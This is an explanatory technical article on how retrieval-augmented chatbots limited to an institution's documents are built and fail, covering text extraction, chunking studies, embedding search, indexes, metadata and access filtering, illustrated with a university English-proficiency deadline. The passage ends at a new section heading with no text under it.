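# Retrieval-augmented chatbots restricted to supplied documents: how they are built and how they fail

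## What a chatbot restricted to supplied documents is

A chatbot restricted to supplied documents is a question-answering program that combines a search engine over texts an institution has chosen with a large language model that writes an answer from the search results. The general technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where retrieval is the search and generation is the writing. Universities use such chatbots to answer questions about admission and degree rules, and companies use them for questions about contracts or internal procedures. The operator sets the restriction with a written instruction that tells the model to use only the passages the search has supplied (a data-only instruction), and often adds what the model should reply when those passages hold no answer.

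### What the model does with a prompt

A GPT-class model, the kind behind ChatGPT, continues text. Its input, called the prompt, is everything the operator's software gives it at one time, which may include instructions, the user's question and pages of other material. The model calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025) gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The choice is partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

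The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers. During training, the developer repeatedly has the model predict the next word in a stretch of text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more probable. Parametric knowledge is what the model has learned through this process, such as that Paris is the capital of France or what a master's degree is. OpenAI calls its models "learning machines, not databases". Parametric knowledge has no entries that an operator could look up or correct one at a time, and it has no source or date attached.

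Supplying documents in a prompt changes only the text that the model continues, not its parameters. If the prompt contains a sentence giving a deadline of 12 months, "12 months" becomes a very probable continuation of a question about that deadline, even if the rule was not in the model's training data. But the parameters still affect every word of the answer, and nothing in the answer shows which parts were made probable by the supplied text and which by training.

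### Why an institution does not want answers from training

*A RAG-Based Institutional Assistant* (Kuratomi, Pirozelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for the University of São Paulo (USP). It illustrates its test questions with a rule about English. Master's students must prove their proficiency in English within 12 months of enrolment, while doctoral students and "direct doctorate" students, who skip the master's degree, must prove it at enrolment. A student might well ask, "How long do I have to prove my English?"

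A general model can answer that without any documents, because many universities publish language requirements, but the answer will be about universities in general. *Enhancing Admission Inquiry Responses with Fine-Tuned Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that replies to admissions questions can be vague or confuse one university with another. Kuratomi and colleagues consider the limitation most pressing when the answer depends on documents that are private, hard to access or often updated. Private documents are the simple case, because training cannot have taught the model the contents of a text the developer never had.

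The English rule shows how local a rule can be. The model answer that Kuratomi and colleagues give with it refers to master's courses "at USP", as if the university had one deadline. It does not. USP (2024), in its general graduate regulations, leaves the deadline to the committee that runs each programme and sets only a ceiling, half the permitted length of the course. USP (2025) still applied that ceiling in its guidance to programmes. The deadlines that result differ a good deal, as USP's *Regulamento do Programa de Pós-Graduação em Física* (2026) for physics, USP's *Regulamento do Programa de Pós-Graduação* (2021) for computer science and the language rules of USP (2021) for architecture make plain:

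| Programme | Master's | Doctorate | Direct doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule in the example | 12 months | at enrolment | at enrolment |
| Physics | 18 months | 28 months | 34 months |
| Computer science | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Architecture (a foreign language) | 12 months | 12 months | 30 months |

So the rule in the example almost certainly belongs to a single programme. Its paragraph number, V.1, supports this, because the English rules for physics and computer science are also under V.1. Kuratomi and colleagues meant to collect only university-level documents, but USP issued the physics regulation as an annex to a resolution of its central graduate office, and the example rule may have entered their collection the same way. The distinction matters to students because USP's general regulations allow it to remove a student who fails to meet a requirement in time.

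Rules also change. The physics regulation dates from March 2026 and replaces one from March 2022, and USP gave students already enrolled 90 days to decide whether to move to the new one. Two physics students can therefore be under different rules on the same day, and a model whose training ended in 2025 was not trained on the newer text. *hoBIT* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that identical advising questions at Korea University can also need different answers, depending on department, admission cohort and degree programme. At Can Tho University in Vietnam, according to *REBot* (2025), students have to piece the regulations together from a handbook, departmental websites and PDF files, and the policies change frequently.

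### Where the design came from

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and joined two components: a retriever, which scores passages for a given question, and a generator, which writes the answer. The generator was BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

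$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

where $z$ runs over the $k$ best-scoring passages, $\eta$ stands for the retriever's parameters and $\theta$ for the generator's. In words: the generator works out how probable the answer is given each passage separately, and the sum weights each result by the retriever's score for that passage.

Since both components appear in one formula, one training process can adjust both. Lewis and colleagues supplied only questions and correct answers, without labeling the right passage for each question. When a passage made the correct answer more probable, training raised its score for that question. They kept the component that turns passages into numbers fixed, because changing it would have meant rebuilding the index of all 21 million passages.

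"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" treats parametric knowledge, which the model learned in training, as useful. Some of the paper's test questions had no answer in Wikipedia, and it notes that the model could still produce something reasonable from its parameters. In one example, the model writes a quiz clue about Hemingway. A retrieved passage steers it towards *The Sun Also Rises*, and after the first word its parameters seem to be enough to finish the title. A restricted chatbot, such as one for a university advice service, uses the same method but is not supposed to fill gaps in the documents with parametric knowledge.

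These chatbots now usually combine parts built by different people. A small off-the-shelf model searches the documents, a large general-purpose model writes the answer, and neither is trained to work with the other. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a typical system, which uses an off-the-shelf model for the similarity search, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for the answer, and a final step that inserts links to the sources. All the retrieved passages go into one prompt. There is no longer an explicit weighted sum, so any weighing of one passage against another happens inside the language model, where the operator cannot inspect it.

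Training the search component and the language model separately has practical advantages. Joint training was fragile, as Kuratomi and colleagues recount, because the generator could learn to ignore the retrieved text. Separate parts are also easier to replace and to test individually, and an institution that rents its language model over the internet can seldom train it together with a search component. Kuratomi and colleagues chose separate parts partly for another reason, which is that a jointly trained system would, they write, need constant retraining as new documents arrive. That reason looks weak, because Lewis and colleagues exchanged a 2018 Wikipedia index for one from 2016 without retraining anything, and presented the ability to do so as a main attraction of their design. The drawback of separate training is that the operator has to use written instructions to get the model to rely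 on the documents as much as it wants.

### One question through the pipeline

Before any student asks a question, software cuts the university's documents into chunks, usually of a few hundred words each. One of these chunks contains the English rule. An embedding model then converts every chunk into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The model has been trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The embeddings go into a vector store, a database that can find the lists nearest to a given one.

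Now the student types "How long do I have to prove my English?" The same embedding model converts the question into a list of numbers, and the vector store compares it with the list for every chunk. The USP system does this by taking the dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The question and the rule share few words, since the regulation has "demonstrate proficiency" where the student wrote "prove", but their lists will still be close if the embedding model is good. (Many systems also offer keyword search, an older method that ranks chunks by the words they share with the question.) The store uses top-k retrieval, which returns the $k$ highest-scoring chunks, for instance five, even if none of them contains an answer.

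Next, the software assembles a prompt. Kuratomi and colleagues include some background on the university, instructions for the task, the retrieved chunks with the title and date of each source document, and the student's question. The language model receives all of this as one text and continues it. If this works, the model writes roughly that master's students have 12 months from enrolment to prove their English, while doctoral students must do so when they enrol. The student never mentioned a degree, so a good answer has to give both deadlines or ask which applies. It should also ask about the programme, but nothing in the rule's wording would prompt that. Unless the document's title identifies the programme, nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer may depend on it.

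### The promise and where it can break

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) describe the implicit contract of such a system as "answer from my documents or say you cannot". All three are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, which sells such a system. Saying that the available material does not support an answer is called abstention, and it matters as much as answering from the documents. Some operators provide for it explicitly. The prompt for *Marcel* (2025), a chatbot for student enquiries, instructs the model to answer only if the retrieved documents are sufficient, and otherwise to return a set reply that begins "Unfortunately, I cannot answer". Because such an instruction is only text in the prompt, it makes this behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it.

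For the English question, the promise can break at six points:

- The store does not contain the text. Kuratomi and colleagues left out the regulations of individual institutes, campuses and departments, so a question about one of those may have no passage to find. The chatbot should then decline.
- The search does not return it. The rule is in the store, but five chunks about enrolment dates or courses taught in English score higher, and the model never receives the one that counts.
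- The model receives the passage and ignores it. It may build its answer on something else in the prompt, or decline although the deadline is right there, which is over-abstention.
- The model misreads the passage. Two deadlines stand in one sentence, and a doctoral student gets the one for master's students.
- The passage is out of date. A store that still held the 2022 physics regulation this autumn could yield a perfectly accurate account of a rule that no longer applies to new students.
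- Parametric knowledge takes the passage's place, and the student gets a deadline typical of the universities in the training text. This can follow a failed search, but it can also happen with the right passage in the prompt.

Most of these failures look the same to the student, who sees a fluent sentence with a deadline in it. Their repairs have little in common. Adding documents doesn't help if the search misses them, and a better search engine will still retrieve a repealed rule as readily as a current one.

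### False answers and unsupported answers

People use "hallucination" both for false answers and for grounding violations, which are answers the system gives without support from its documents, whether or not they are true. Do Rosario and colleagues separate the two. The same reply, "12 months", can be an example of either.

Suppose a master's student in physics asks the English question, and the search returns the passage with the 12-month rule, which belongs to some other programme. The chatbot replies "12 months". The passage supports this fully, so the answer would get top marks for faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. It is also wrong, because physics allows 18. (This particular student merely sits the exam six months early. A doctoral student under the example rule who hears "12 months" turns up to enrol without a certificate.)

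Now suppose the student belongs to the programme that really has the 12-month rule, and the store contains nothing about languages. The chatbot still replies "12 months" because one-year deadlines are common in the text the model trained on, a mechanism that do Rosario and colleagues call parametric leakage. The answer is true, but it is a grounding violation. Anyone who checks the reply only against the facts will count it as a success, and the student has no document to check it against.

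An answer can have both faults, as when the model misreads a passage and gives a deadline that is neither true nor supported. According to do Rosario and colleagues, even a lucky guess is a violation, because the same behaviour produces a confident invention wherever training supplied no correct answer. They expect that training will normally lack the correct answers to questions about an institution's private documents.

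## How documents become a searchable index

Universities publish their rules as PDF files and web pages, but an embedding model accepts only plain text, and only a limited amount at a time. Software therefore has to extract the text from each file, then split it into pieces and embed them. Extraction errors are hard to spot later because, if a rule is lost, the chatbot answers as if the rule did not exist.

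### Extracting the text

A PDF file mainly records where each character goes on the page, so extraction software often has to infer from position and size whether a line is a heading, a table cell or a footnote. Web pages mark their headings, but they surround the useful text with menus, footers and cookie notices.

The admissions system in *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* uses a crawler that opens each web page in a browser, so that text inside fold-out sections loads too. The crawler keeps headings as markers in the extracted text and removes menus, footers, and any block of text that appears on more than half of a university's pages. This rule would also remove a notice such as "for first-year applicants only" if the university printed it on every page. The crawler skips links to PDF files, so it misses any policy that a university publishes only as a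 PDF.

The system first reads the characters stored in each PDF file it processes. If it finds fewer than 50 per page, it switches to optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies letters in a picture of the page. If a scanned regulation has a long digital stamp on every page, the stamp alone could pass the 50-character test, and the system would then store the stamp's text but not the regulation's.

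Tables are harder to index because their meaning depends on the grid. Simple extraction turns one row of the language deadlines for USP's programmes into "Physics 18 months 28 months 34 months". If the column headings end up in another chunk, nothing in the text connects 18 months with the master's degree. Tables stored as images may not be extracted at all. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the guide to an interface that OpenAI scheduled for closure in August 2026, said that its software could not yet parse images inside documents, including images of tables.

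Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer (2026), in *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts*, show how much leftover clutter can affect retrieval. They indexed thirteen theses and asked ten questions about each. Their cleaning left remnants of the front pages, including the rows of dots that lead to page numbers in a table of contents. For questions about the author, title or supervisors, the median retrieval score was 0 with every splitting method they tried. For questions about a thesis's content, the best method had a median of about 0.5. They note that their scoring is harsh on the title-page questions, so the true gap may be smaller.

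People can do this work themselves when there are few documents. In *Generative AI-Based Virtual Assistant Using Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Verşebeniuc, Elands and colleagues (2026) at Maastricht University split the rules for student projects by hand to keep such noise out.

### Where to cut

Embedding models have a maximum input length. For the models tested in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it ranges from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Even a regulation that fits within the limit would be a poor unit to search, because a search cannot locate a particular article when the whole text has only one embedding.

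The simplest way to split a document is by fixed length. Each chunk is, say, 500 tokens long (about 350 words) and starts a little before the end of the previous one. If the overlap is $O$ tokens, any passage of up to $O$ tokens appears whole in at least one chunk, but longer passages may be cut in two. With chunks of $K$ tokens, overlap increases the number of chunks to store by a factor of about $K/(K-O)$. A common variant, recursive splitting, cuts at a paragraph break if possible, then at a line break, then at a space, so it rarely cuts in the middle of a sentence.

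Regulations can be split more naturally, because they are already divided into numbered articles. The software can cut the text at each heading or article number, provided the extraction has kept those markers. It usually needs size limits as well, because some articles are one line long and others fill two pages.

A third approach is to cut the text by meaning. In semantic chunking, the software embeds every sentence, compares each with the next, and cuts where the similarity drops sharply. Other methods use a language model. LumberChunker prompts a language model to identify where the topic changes. Another method uses the model to rewrite the document as a list of single facts, each of which becomes a chunk.

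All of these methods involve the same trade-off over chunk size. The title of a regulation names the programme, but the English rule may be several pages later. A very small chunk might contain only "within 12 months of enrolment", which would match the student's question well but would not identify the degree or programme the deadline applies to. A very large chunk would keep more of that information, but it would also contain rules about scholarships, supervisors and travel money, and a single embedding would have to represent them all.

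### Comparing a question with a chunk

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity. For a question $q$ and a chunk $c$, each a list of $n$ numbers,

$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\|q\|\,\|c\|}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i^2}}$$

The top line is the dot product, and the bottom line divides it by the lengths of the two lists. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. (It can also be negative.)

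Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the individual numbers have no names. For a toy example, suppose there are three, which stand for language requirements, time limits and money. "How long do I have to prove my English?" is mostly about language and partly about time, so let it be (2, 1, 0). The store holds three chunks:

| Chunk | Embedding | Dot product with the question | Length | Cosine similarity |
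|---|---|---|---|---|
| The English rule | (3, 2, 0) | 8 | 3.61 | 0.99 |
| Courses taught in English | (3, 0, 1) | 6 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| Dates of scholarship payments | (0, 2, 2) | 2 | 2.83 | 0.32 |

For the English rule, the dot product is 2×3 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 8. The question vector has length √5 ≈ 2.24 and the chunk vector has length √13 ≈ 3.61. Dividing 8 by the product of these lengths, about 8.06, gives a cosine similarity of 0.99, and the right chunk ranks first.

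Dividing by length matters when embeddings differ in length. Doubling the courses chunk's embedding to (6, 0, 2) would raise its dot product to 12, above the English rule's, but leave its cosine at 0.85. Many embedding models produce only embeddings of length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine.

Combining several topics in one large chunk can make each of them harder to find. Many embedding models average over the tokens of a text, so a long chunk's embedding is roughly the average of its parts' embeddings. Suppose, in the same example, the software puts the English rule into one chunk with the scholarship dates and a rule on travel money, (0, 1, 3). The three lists add up to (3, 5, 5), which points in the same direction as their average. Its cosine with the question is 11 / (2.24 × 7.68) ≈ 0.64. The chunk about courses taught in English, still at 0.85, now ranks first, even though the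 store contains the answer word for word.

If the store did not contain the English rule, the formula would still score every other chunk. The courses chunk would rank first with 0.85, which looks like a good match. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* has an example with real embeddings. For the question "When did we go to the moon?", a sentence about the first lunar landing scores 65%, one about Neil Armstrong 43%, and "When I ate the moon cake, it was delicious" 28%. If the store held only the moon cake sentence, that sentence would be the top result.

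An operator can set a minimum score, and the search leaves out any chunk that scores below it. In the toy store, a minimum of 0.9 would keep the English rule and reject the courses. But it would also have rejected the blurred chunk that contained the answer, and OpenAI warns that a higher minimum may exclude useful results.

### Searching without looking at everything

An exact search compares the question with every chunk. For 10,000 chunks of 768 numbers each, this takes about 7.7 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in milliseconds. A single university may well need nothing faster. For collections of many millions of chunks, or many users at once, vector stores use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only a small part of the store.

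HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a widely used index, is a graph of embeddings. While building it, the software links each embedding to several nearby ones. It also places a small random selection of the embeddings in a sparser graph above the first, an even smaller selection above that, and so on. A search starts in the top layer and repeatedly moves to the linked embedding closest to the question. When no link leads any closer, it drops to the next layer and continues from the same embedding. In the bottom layer, which holds every chunk, the software keeps a list of the best candidates it has found and returns the top $k$.

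What HNSW gives up is the guarantee of finding the nearest chunk. The search can get stuck in a neighbourhood where every link leads further away, while a closer chunk sits in a part of the graph that it never visited. The English rule could then have the highest cosine in the store and still be missing from the results. A longer candidate list makes this rarer and the search slower, and the links take up extra memory. (IVF, another common index, sorts the embeddings into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest to the question. It can miss a chunk that lies just across a cluster's border.)

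### Recall at k

To find out how often a search succeeds, a tester needs questions for which someone has marked the relevant chunks. The standard measure is then recall at $k$:

$$\text{recall@}k=\frac{\text{number of relevant chunks among the first } k \text{ results}}{\text{number of relevant chunks in the store}}$$

If a full answer to the English question requires the deadline and a separate list of accepted tests, but only the deadline is among the first five results, recall@5 is 1/2. Testers average this score over all questions. A larger $k$ never lowers recall, but it lengthens the prompt.

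Marking chunks takes work, and the marks no longer apply if the operator changes how documents are split. Verşebeniuc and colleagues therefore also used a substitute called context recall, the share of sentences in a reference answer that the retrieved text supports. Engineers of approximate indexes use "recall" differently, to mean the share of the truly nearest chunks that the fast search finds. An index can score 100% on this measure and still return nothing useful if the nearest chunks do not contain the answer.

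Many comparisons instead report nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that depends on the order of the results. Each result contributes its relevance divided by $\log_2(i+1)$, where $i$ is its rank, so a relevant chunk counts fully in first place and half in third. The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the highest sum possible.

### What comparisons of splitting methods found

The largest difference on record between chunking methods is probably misleading, because it mainly shows that tiny chunks work badly. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) compared 36 methods in six subject areas with five embedding models. Chunks of two whole paragraphs, each overlapping the next by one paragraph, did best, with an average nDCG@5 of 0.459. Splitting by a fixed number of characters scored 0.244 and put a fully relevant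 chunk first for only 2–3% of questions, compared with 24% for paragraphs. But those fixed-length chunks were only 100 characters long, too short to hold the sentence about master's and doctoral deadlines, and the study's fixed token chunks had only 50 tokens.

At more usual chunk sizes, the gap is small. Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a fixed size of 512 with an overlap of 50, and measured how often a search returned relevant text in the first five results. Fixed-length chunks averaged 87.7%, and a form of semantic chunking, the best method that worked on every dataset, averaged 89.4%. Answers scored 3.76 out of 5 with the fixed-length chunks and 3.86 with the semantic ones. Fixed-length splitting took less than a second per dataset, while semantic chunking took five minutes on average. Methods that use language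 models took hours, and on several datasets they did not finish within the 48-hour limit.

The same study reports a bigger advantage for semantic chunking in recall@10, 53.8% against 44.8%. Part of that advantage may come from how the study measured recall. Where a dataset did not mark the exact passage containing the answer, Śmigielski and colleagues counted every chunk of the right document as relevant. Ten results cannot cover a novel split into thousands of chunks, so a method that makes fewer chunks has an advantage on those datasets even if it does not split the text in better places.

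Zhou and colleagues found that the best method depends on what the search has to tell apart. They tested six methods on two tasks: finding the right document in a collection, and finding the right passage within one book. With one of their four embedding models, the results for five of the methods were as follows (the columns use slightly different scores and are comparable only downwards):

| Splitting method | Across a collection (nDCG@10) | Within one book (DCG@10) |
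|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 0.495 | 0.457 |
| Fixed length, 256 tokens | 0.485 | 0.435 |
| Semantic chunking | 0.473 | 0.411 |
| Language model picks the breaks | 0.469 | 0.564 |
| Language model rewrites as single facts | 0.389 | 0.418 |

Letting a language model pick the breaks was clearly best within a book but gave no benefit across a collection. It also processed about one document per second, compared with 1,854 for splitting by paragraph. Splitting by paragraph scored well in the first column, but its results for the collections hardly changed when Zhou and colleagues tried a technique that gives each chunk information from the rest of its document. This suggests that most of those documents were a single paragraph, so they were never actually split.

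A question about USP's rules combines both tasks, because the search has to find the physics regulation among dozens of similar ones and then the English rule within it. Neither column shows which method would do this best.

*Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) compared ways of cutting documents with headings into chunks, keeping the average chunk length at around 250 tokens so that only the position of the cuts differed. Cutting at section boundaries beat cutting at fixed intervals, on both Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, and adding the section's heading to each chunk helped a little more. The gains were small, about one or two hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. Results got worse when the software first picked the five most promising sections and ranked only the chunks within them. On the larger collection, those five sections included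 one with the evidence for only about a fifth of the questions.

Splitting documents by their structure can also make the index smaller. *StrucChunk* (2026) split the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, along its own divisions and covered every section with 40.3% fewer chunks than recursive splitting. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026), splitting by structure produced 911 chunks and an average search time of 431 milliseconds, compared with 4,014 chunks and 510 milliseconds for fixed-length splitting, and 10,685 chunks and 846 milliseconds for semantic chunking. However, fewer chunks from the same text means longer chunks, which make prompts longer and offset some of the saving.

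*Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that fixed-length chunks did best at 500 tokens and worse at both smaller and larger sizes. However, scores ranged only from 0.67 to 0.72, on 40 questions.

### Adding the document's context to each chunk

An operator can add a short description of its source to each chunk instead of making the chunk larger. This is most useful when a store holds many documents of the same form. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) describes "document-level retrieval mismatch", a failure in which the search picks chunks from a wrong document that resembles the right one. USP's programme regulations seem prone to this failure because their English rules are nearly identical. If only the title names the programme, the embeddings of two such rules will be very similar, and little will distinguish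 the physics rule from the others in a search.

The remedy that takes the least computation is to put the document's title, or the full path of headings, at the top of each chunk before embedding it. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* instead adds one summary of the document to all its chunks. Contextual retrieval, a method from the AI company Anthropic, has a language model write 50 to 100 tokens of context for each chunk. The version of the prompt in *CRAwLeR* (2026) contains the whole document, the chunk, and a request for "a succinct context to situate this chunk within the overall document". For the English rule, a good result would include the programme's name and the passage's topic, language requirements.

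Late chunking adds context to each chunk without adding text. The embedding model first processes the whole document and produces a list of numbers for each token that reflects the surrounding text. The software then divides the document into chunks and averages the lists within each one.

Anthropic reported that contextual retrieval reduced failures in the top 20 results by 35–49%, but on an internal benchmark, as Kuehlkamp and colleagues point out. Independent tests have been much less favourable. Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, compared eight methods with three embedding models on collections of up to six million documents. For one of the models, the share of relevant documents found within the first 100 results was:

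| Method | 10,000 web documents | 1 million web documents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length (512 tokens) | 82.7% | 57.1% |
| Fixed length with title | 82.6% | 57.3% |
| Fixed length with document summary | 82.4% | 55.6% |
| Fixed length with context for each chunk | 82.2% | not tested |
| Late chunking | 80.2% | 50.5% |
| Semantic chunking | 80.0% | 48.0% |

Growing the collection hurt results far more than any choice of method did. Added summaries looked better when Caspari and colleagues scored the order of the top ten results, but even then they rarely beat added titles. The team argues against adding context to each chunk partly because of the cost, which it estimates at $9.60 to $14.73 for 10,000 documents. That amount is trivial for a university, so the stronger objection is that the added context brought no clear improvement.

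Kuehlkamp and colleagues tested whether added headings help because of their content or because any extra text changes an embedding. As a placebo, they gave chunks heading paths from unrelated documents. The correct paths beat the placebo by 0.010 on Wikipedia and 0.016 on scientific papers, and the unrelated paths either didn't help or did some harm, so the content does matter. Chunks cut at section boundaries, even without headings, also beat fixed-length chunks with context from a language model.

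In tests by Zhou and colleagues, late chunking usually helped a little in finding the right document, but it lowered the scores for searches within a single book by between 4% and 53% on average, depending on the embedding model. They attribute this to chunks from the same document all carrying its theme, which makes them harder to tell apart. Late chunking would probably also make it harder to find one article among sixty in a regulation.

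A title should help most when the documents are near-identical regulations, but none of these general collections consists of such documents. The table also counts a search as successful if it finds the right document through the wrong chunk. For a university's rules, a sensible starting point is to split the text at the numbered articles and put the document title and headings at the top of each chunk. This takes almost no extra work, and the evidence gives little reason to expect better results from having a language model write the added context. *Reconstructing Context* (2025) does report better results when added context is combined with keyword search.

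### Metadata and access rights

A vector store can keep each embedding with metadata, which are labels that describe the chunk but are not part of its text. The American admissions system records the university, web address, page title, section heading, source type, crawl time, and the chunk's position in the document. The software can use the position to fetch neighbouring chunks and the address to link to the source.

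A page crawled this morning may contain a regulation that the university repealed in March, so the crawl date is not enough to tell whether a rule is in force. The useful labels for a rule are the dates between which each version applies and the people it applies to. Some old versions should stay in the index, because physics students at USP who chose to stay under the 2022 regulation still need it. A chatbot that knows a student's programme and year of entry can restrict the search to the version that applies, which it could not identify by comparing the question with the text.

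A filter restricts a search to certain files. In OpenAI's vector stores, an operator can attach up to 16 attributes to each file and have the software select files by attribute before the similarity search begins. OpenAI's guide gives region, date and file name as examples, but an attribute for access rights works the same way.

When a filter enforces access rights, it has to run before the search. Suppose the store also holds staff-only minutes of a committee that decides on individual exemptions from the English requirement. Removing the minutes before a student's search keeps them out of the prompt, so the chatbot cannot disclose them. If the operator instead lets the search return them to anyone and adds an instruction to the prompt not to reveal staff documents to students, the chatbot could still disclose them, because no instruction can guarantee secrecy and a student can keep rephrasing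 the question. Even a polite refusal might confirm that the minutes exist.

Filtering after the search, but before the software assembles the prompt, would also keep the minutes secret. But if eight of the ten nearest chunks are for staff only, the student's answer has to rely on the other two. Filtering before the search yields the ten best chunks that the student may see. In either case, the operator's software should take the user's access rights from the login, not from claims typed into the chat, such as "I work in the graduate office".

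OpenAI attaches attributes to whole files, not to individual chunks, so a handbook that mixes rules for staff and students has to be split before uploading. OpenAI also warns that searches may briefly return text from a file after it is removed.

### The defaults of a hosted vector store

Many operators leave all of this to a hosted service, which extracts, splits, embeds and stores whatever they upload. OpenAI's current documentation gives the first three settings below. The others come from *Assistants File Search*, the guide to the older interface, and may have changed since.

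| Setting | Default | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk length | 800 tokens | 100 to 4,096 |
| Overlap | 400 tokens | up to half the chunk length |
| Results of a search | 10 | up to 50 |
| Minimum score | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Embedding | text-embedding-3-large, 256 numbers | |
| Chunks passed to the model | up to 20, or 16,000 tokens | |

With 800-token chunks, a generous overlap of 400 tokens keeps any passage of up to 400 tokens whole in at least one chunk, but it also stores nearly all the text twice. A regulation of 8,000 tokens becomes 19 chunks instead of 10, and ten neighbouring chunks contain only 4,400 tokens of distinct text. A minimum score of 0 lets the search return passages that have little to do with the question, such as one about moon cakes.

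The default chunk length of 800 tokens suits continuous prose better than regulations. A chunk that long can hold ten short articles, so the English rule shares its embedding with nine others, as it did in the toy example where it lost first place. According to OpenAI's technical reference, *Vector Stores*, an operator can set only the length and overlap of chunks, not have them cut at headings. The operator can instead split the regulation beforehand and upload each article as a separate file with the programme's name at the top. An article shorter than 800 tokens then becomes one chunk and can have its own attributes for version and audience.

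Just as important for a chatbot that may answer only from documents is that OpenAI's file search tool, by default, lets the language model choose when to search. Unless the operator's software forces a search, the model can answer the English question from what it learned in training, without consulting the store.

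## Where similarity search fails

When the search runs, the closest chunks often contain the answer, but the method doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a university's help page lists common questions with the answers behind links, and the software has made the line "How long do I have to prove my English?" a separate chunk. If a student types the same words and the embedding model embeds questions and chunks the same way, the two texts get identical embeddings. The chunk then gets the highest possible cosine similarity, 1, even though it doesn't contain the deadline.

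Developers try to prevent this by training embedding models on pairs of a question and a relevant passage, but that training may not carry over well to new questions. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained two embedding models on some of the questions in BRIGHT, a benchmark of complex questions that counts a document as relevant if it helps to answer the question, even if the two share few words. The models found 96% and 98% of the relevant documents for the training questions, but 15% and 25% for the rest. Questions about a university's rules are mostly easier than BRIGHT's, but similarity search fails on them in different ways.

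### Course codes and form numbers

Similarity search can easily confuse course codes, form numbers, room numbers and the numbers of articles in a regulation. If a student asks whether PHY4101 counts towards the master's degree, the embedding model first breaks the code into tokens, perhaps "PHY", "41" and "01", which also appear in many other codes. The code's meaning doesn't distinguish it from PHY4110 either, so the search can return the rule for the wrong course.

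A code is also a very small part of a chunk, so it has little influence on the chunk's embedding. *SkillRep* (2026), a study of how AI agents search for descriptions of skills, measured this kind of dilution by adding sections that the requests did not need to the correct documents. The additions hurt search that kept one embedding per document, and the study attributes the loss to dilution rather than to the extra length itself.

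The closest thing to a measurement for codes comes from Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Their test collection, LIMIT, consists of 50,000 invented personal profiles, and each question names one thing that two of the people like. Finding them takes little more than matching the name. BM25, the standard form of keyword search, had 94% of the right profiles among its first 100 results. The best of six embedding models had 19%. (Keyword search has its own weakness with codes, since "PHY 4101" with a space may not match "PHY4101".)

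### Negation and exceptions

Similarity search often fails on negated questions. "Which students have to prove their English?" and "Which students do not have to prove their English?" need different passages, although they share a topic and almost all their words. An embedding model can in principle give the word "not" a large effect, because it processes each token together with its neighbours. But similarity of topic usually dominates, and both questions then retrieve the general rule.

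Exceptions in regulations are even harder to find because lawyers often cite the rule by number without naming its subject. An exemption might read "The requirement in V.1 does not apply to holders of a degree from an institution listed in Annex 2". This doesn't mention English or proficiency, so a search about English finds the rule but misses the exception. The chatbot then tells an exempt student to take a test, and the retrieved passage fully supports that answer.

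Negation is one of several logical operations that embeddings handle badly. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller et al.) cites QUEST as a benchmark that current models cannot yet solve. Its queries join categories with logical operators, as in "Moths or Insects or Arthropods of Guadeloupe". A student's request for "courses in English that are not in the evening" has the same kind of structure, and the evening courses will score about as well as the others.

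### Superseded versions

When a store keeps both the 2022 and 2026 versions of USP's physics regulation, many questions will have two candidate chunks, one from each version. If an article did not change, its two chunks may contain the same text and get the same score. If only the number of months changed, the scores will be nearly equal, and the older chunk can easily rank first.

Comparing two embeddings does not test whether one regulation is later than another or was in force on the day the student enrolled. Adding "2026" to the question helps only as much as adding any other number would. A regulation's date usually appears in its title or closing provisions, so the chunk with the deadline may not include the date.

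Old versions also take up places in the results. If the store holds five editions of a regulation, five versions of the same article can fill a top-5 search, all with high scores, and leave no room for the accepted tests or the exemptions.

### Near-identical rules for different groups
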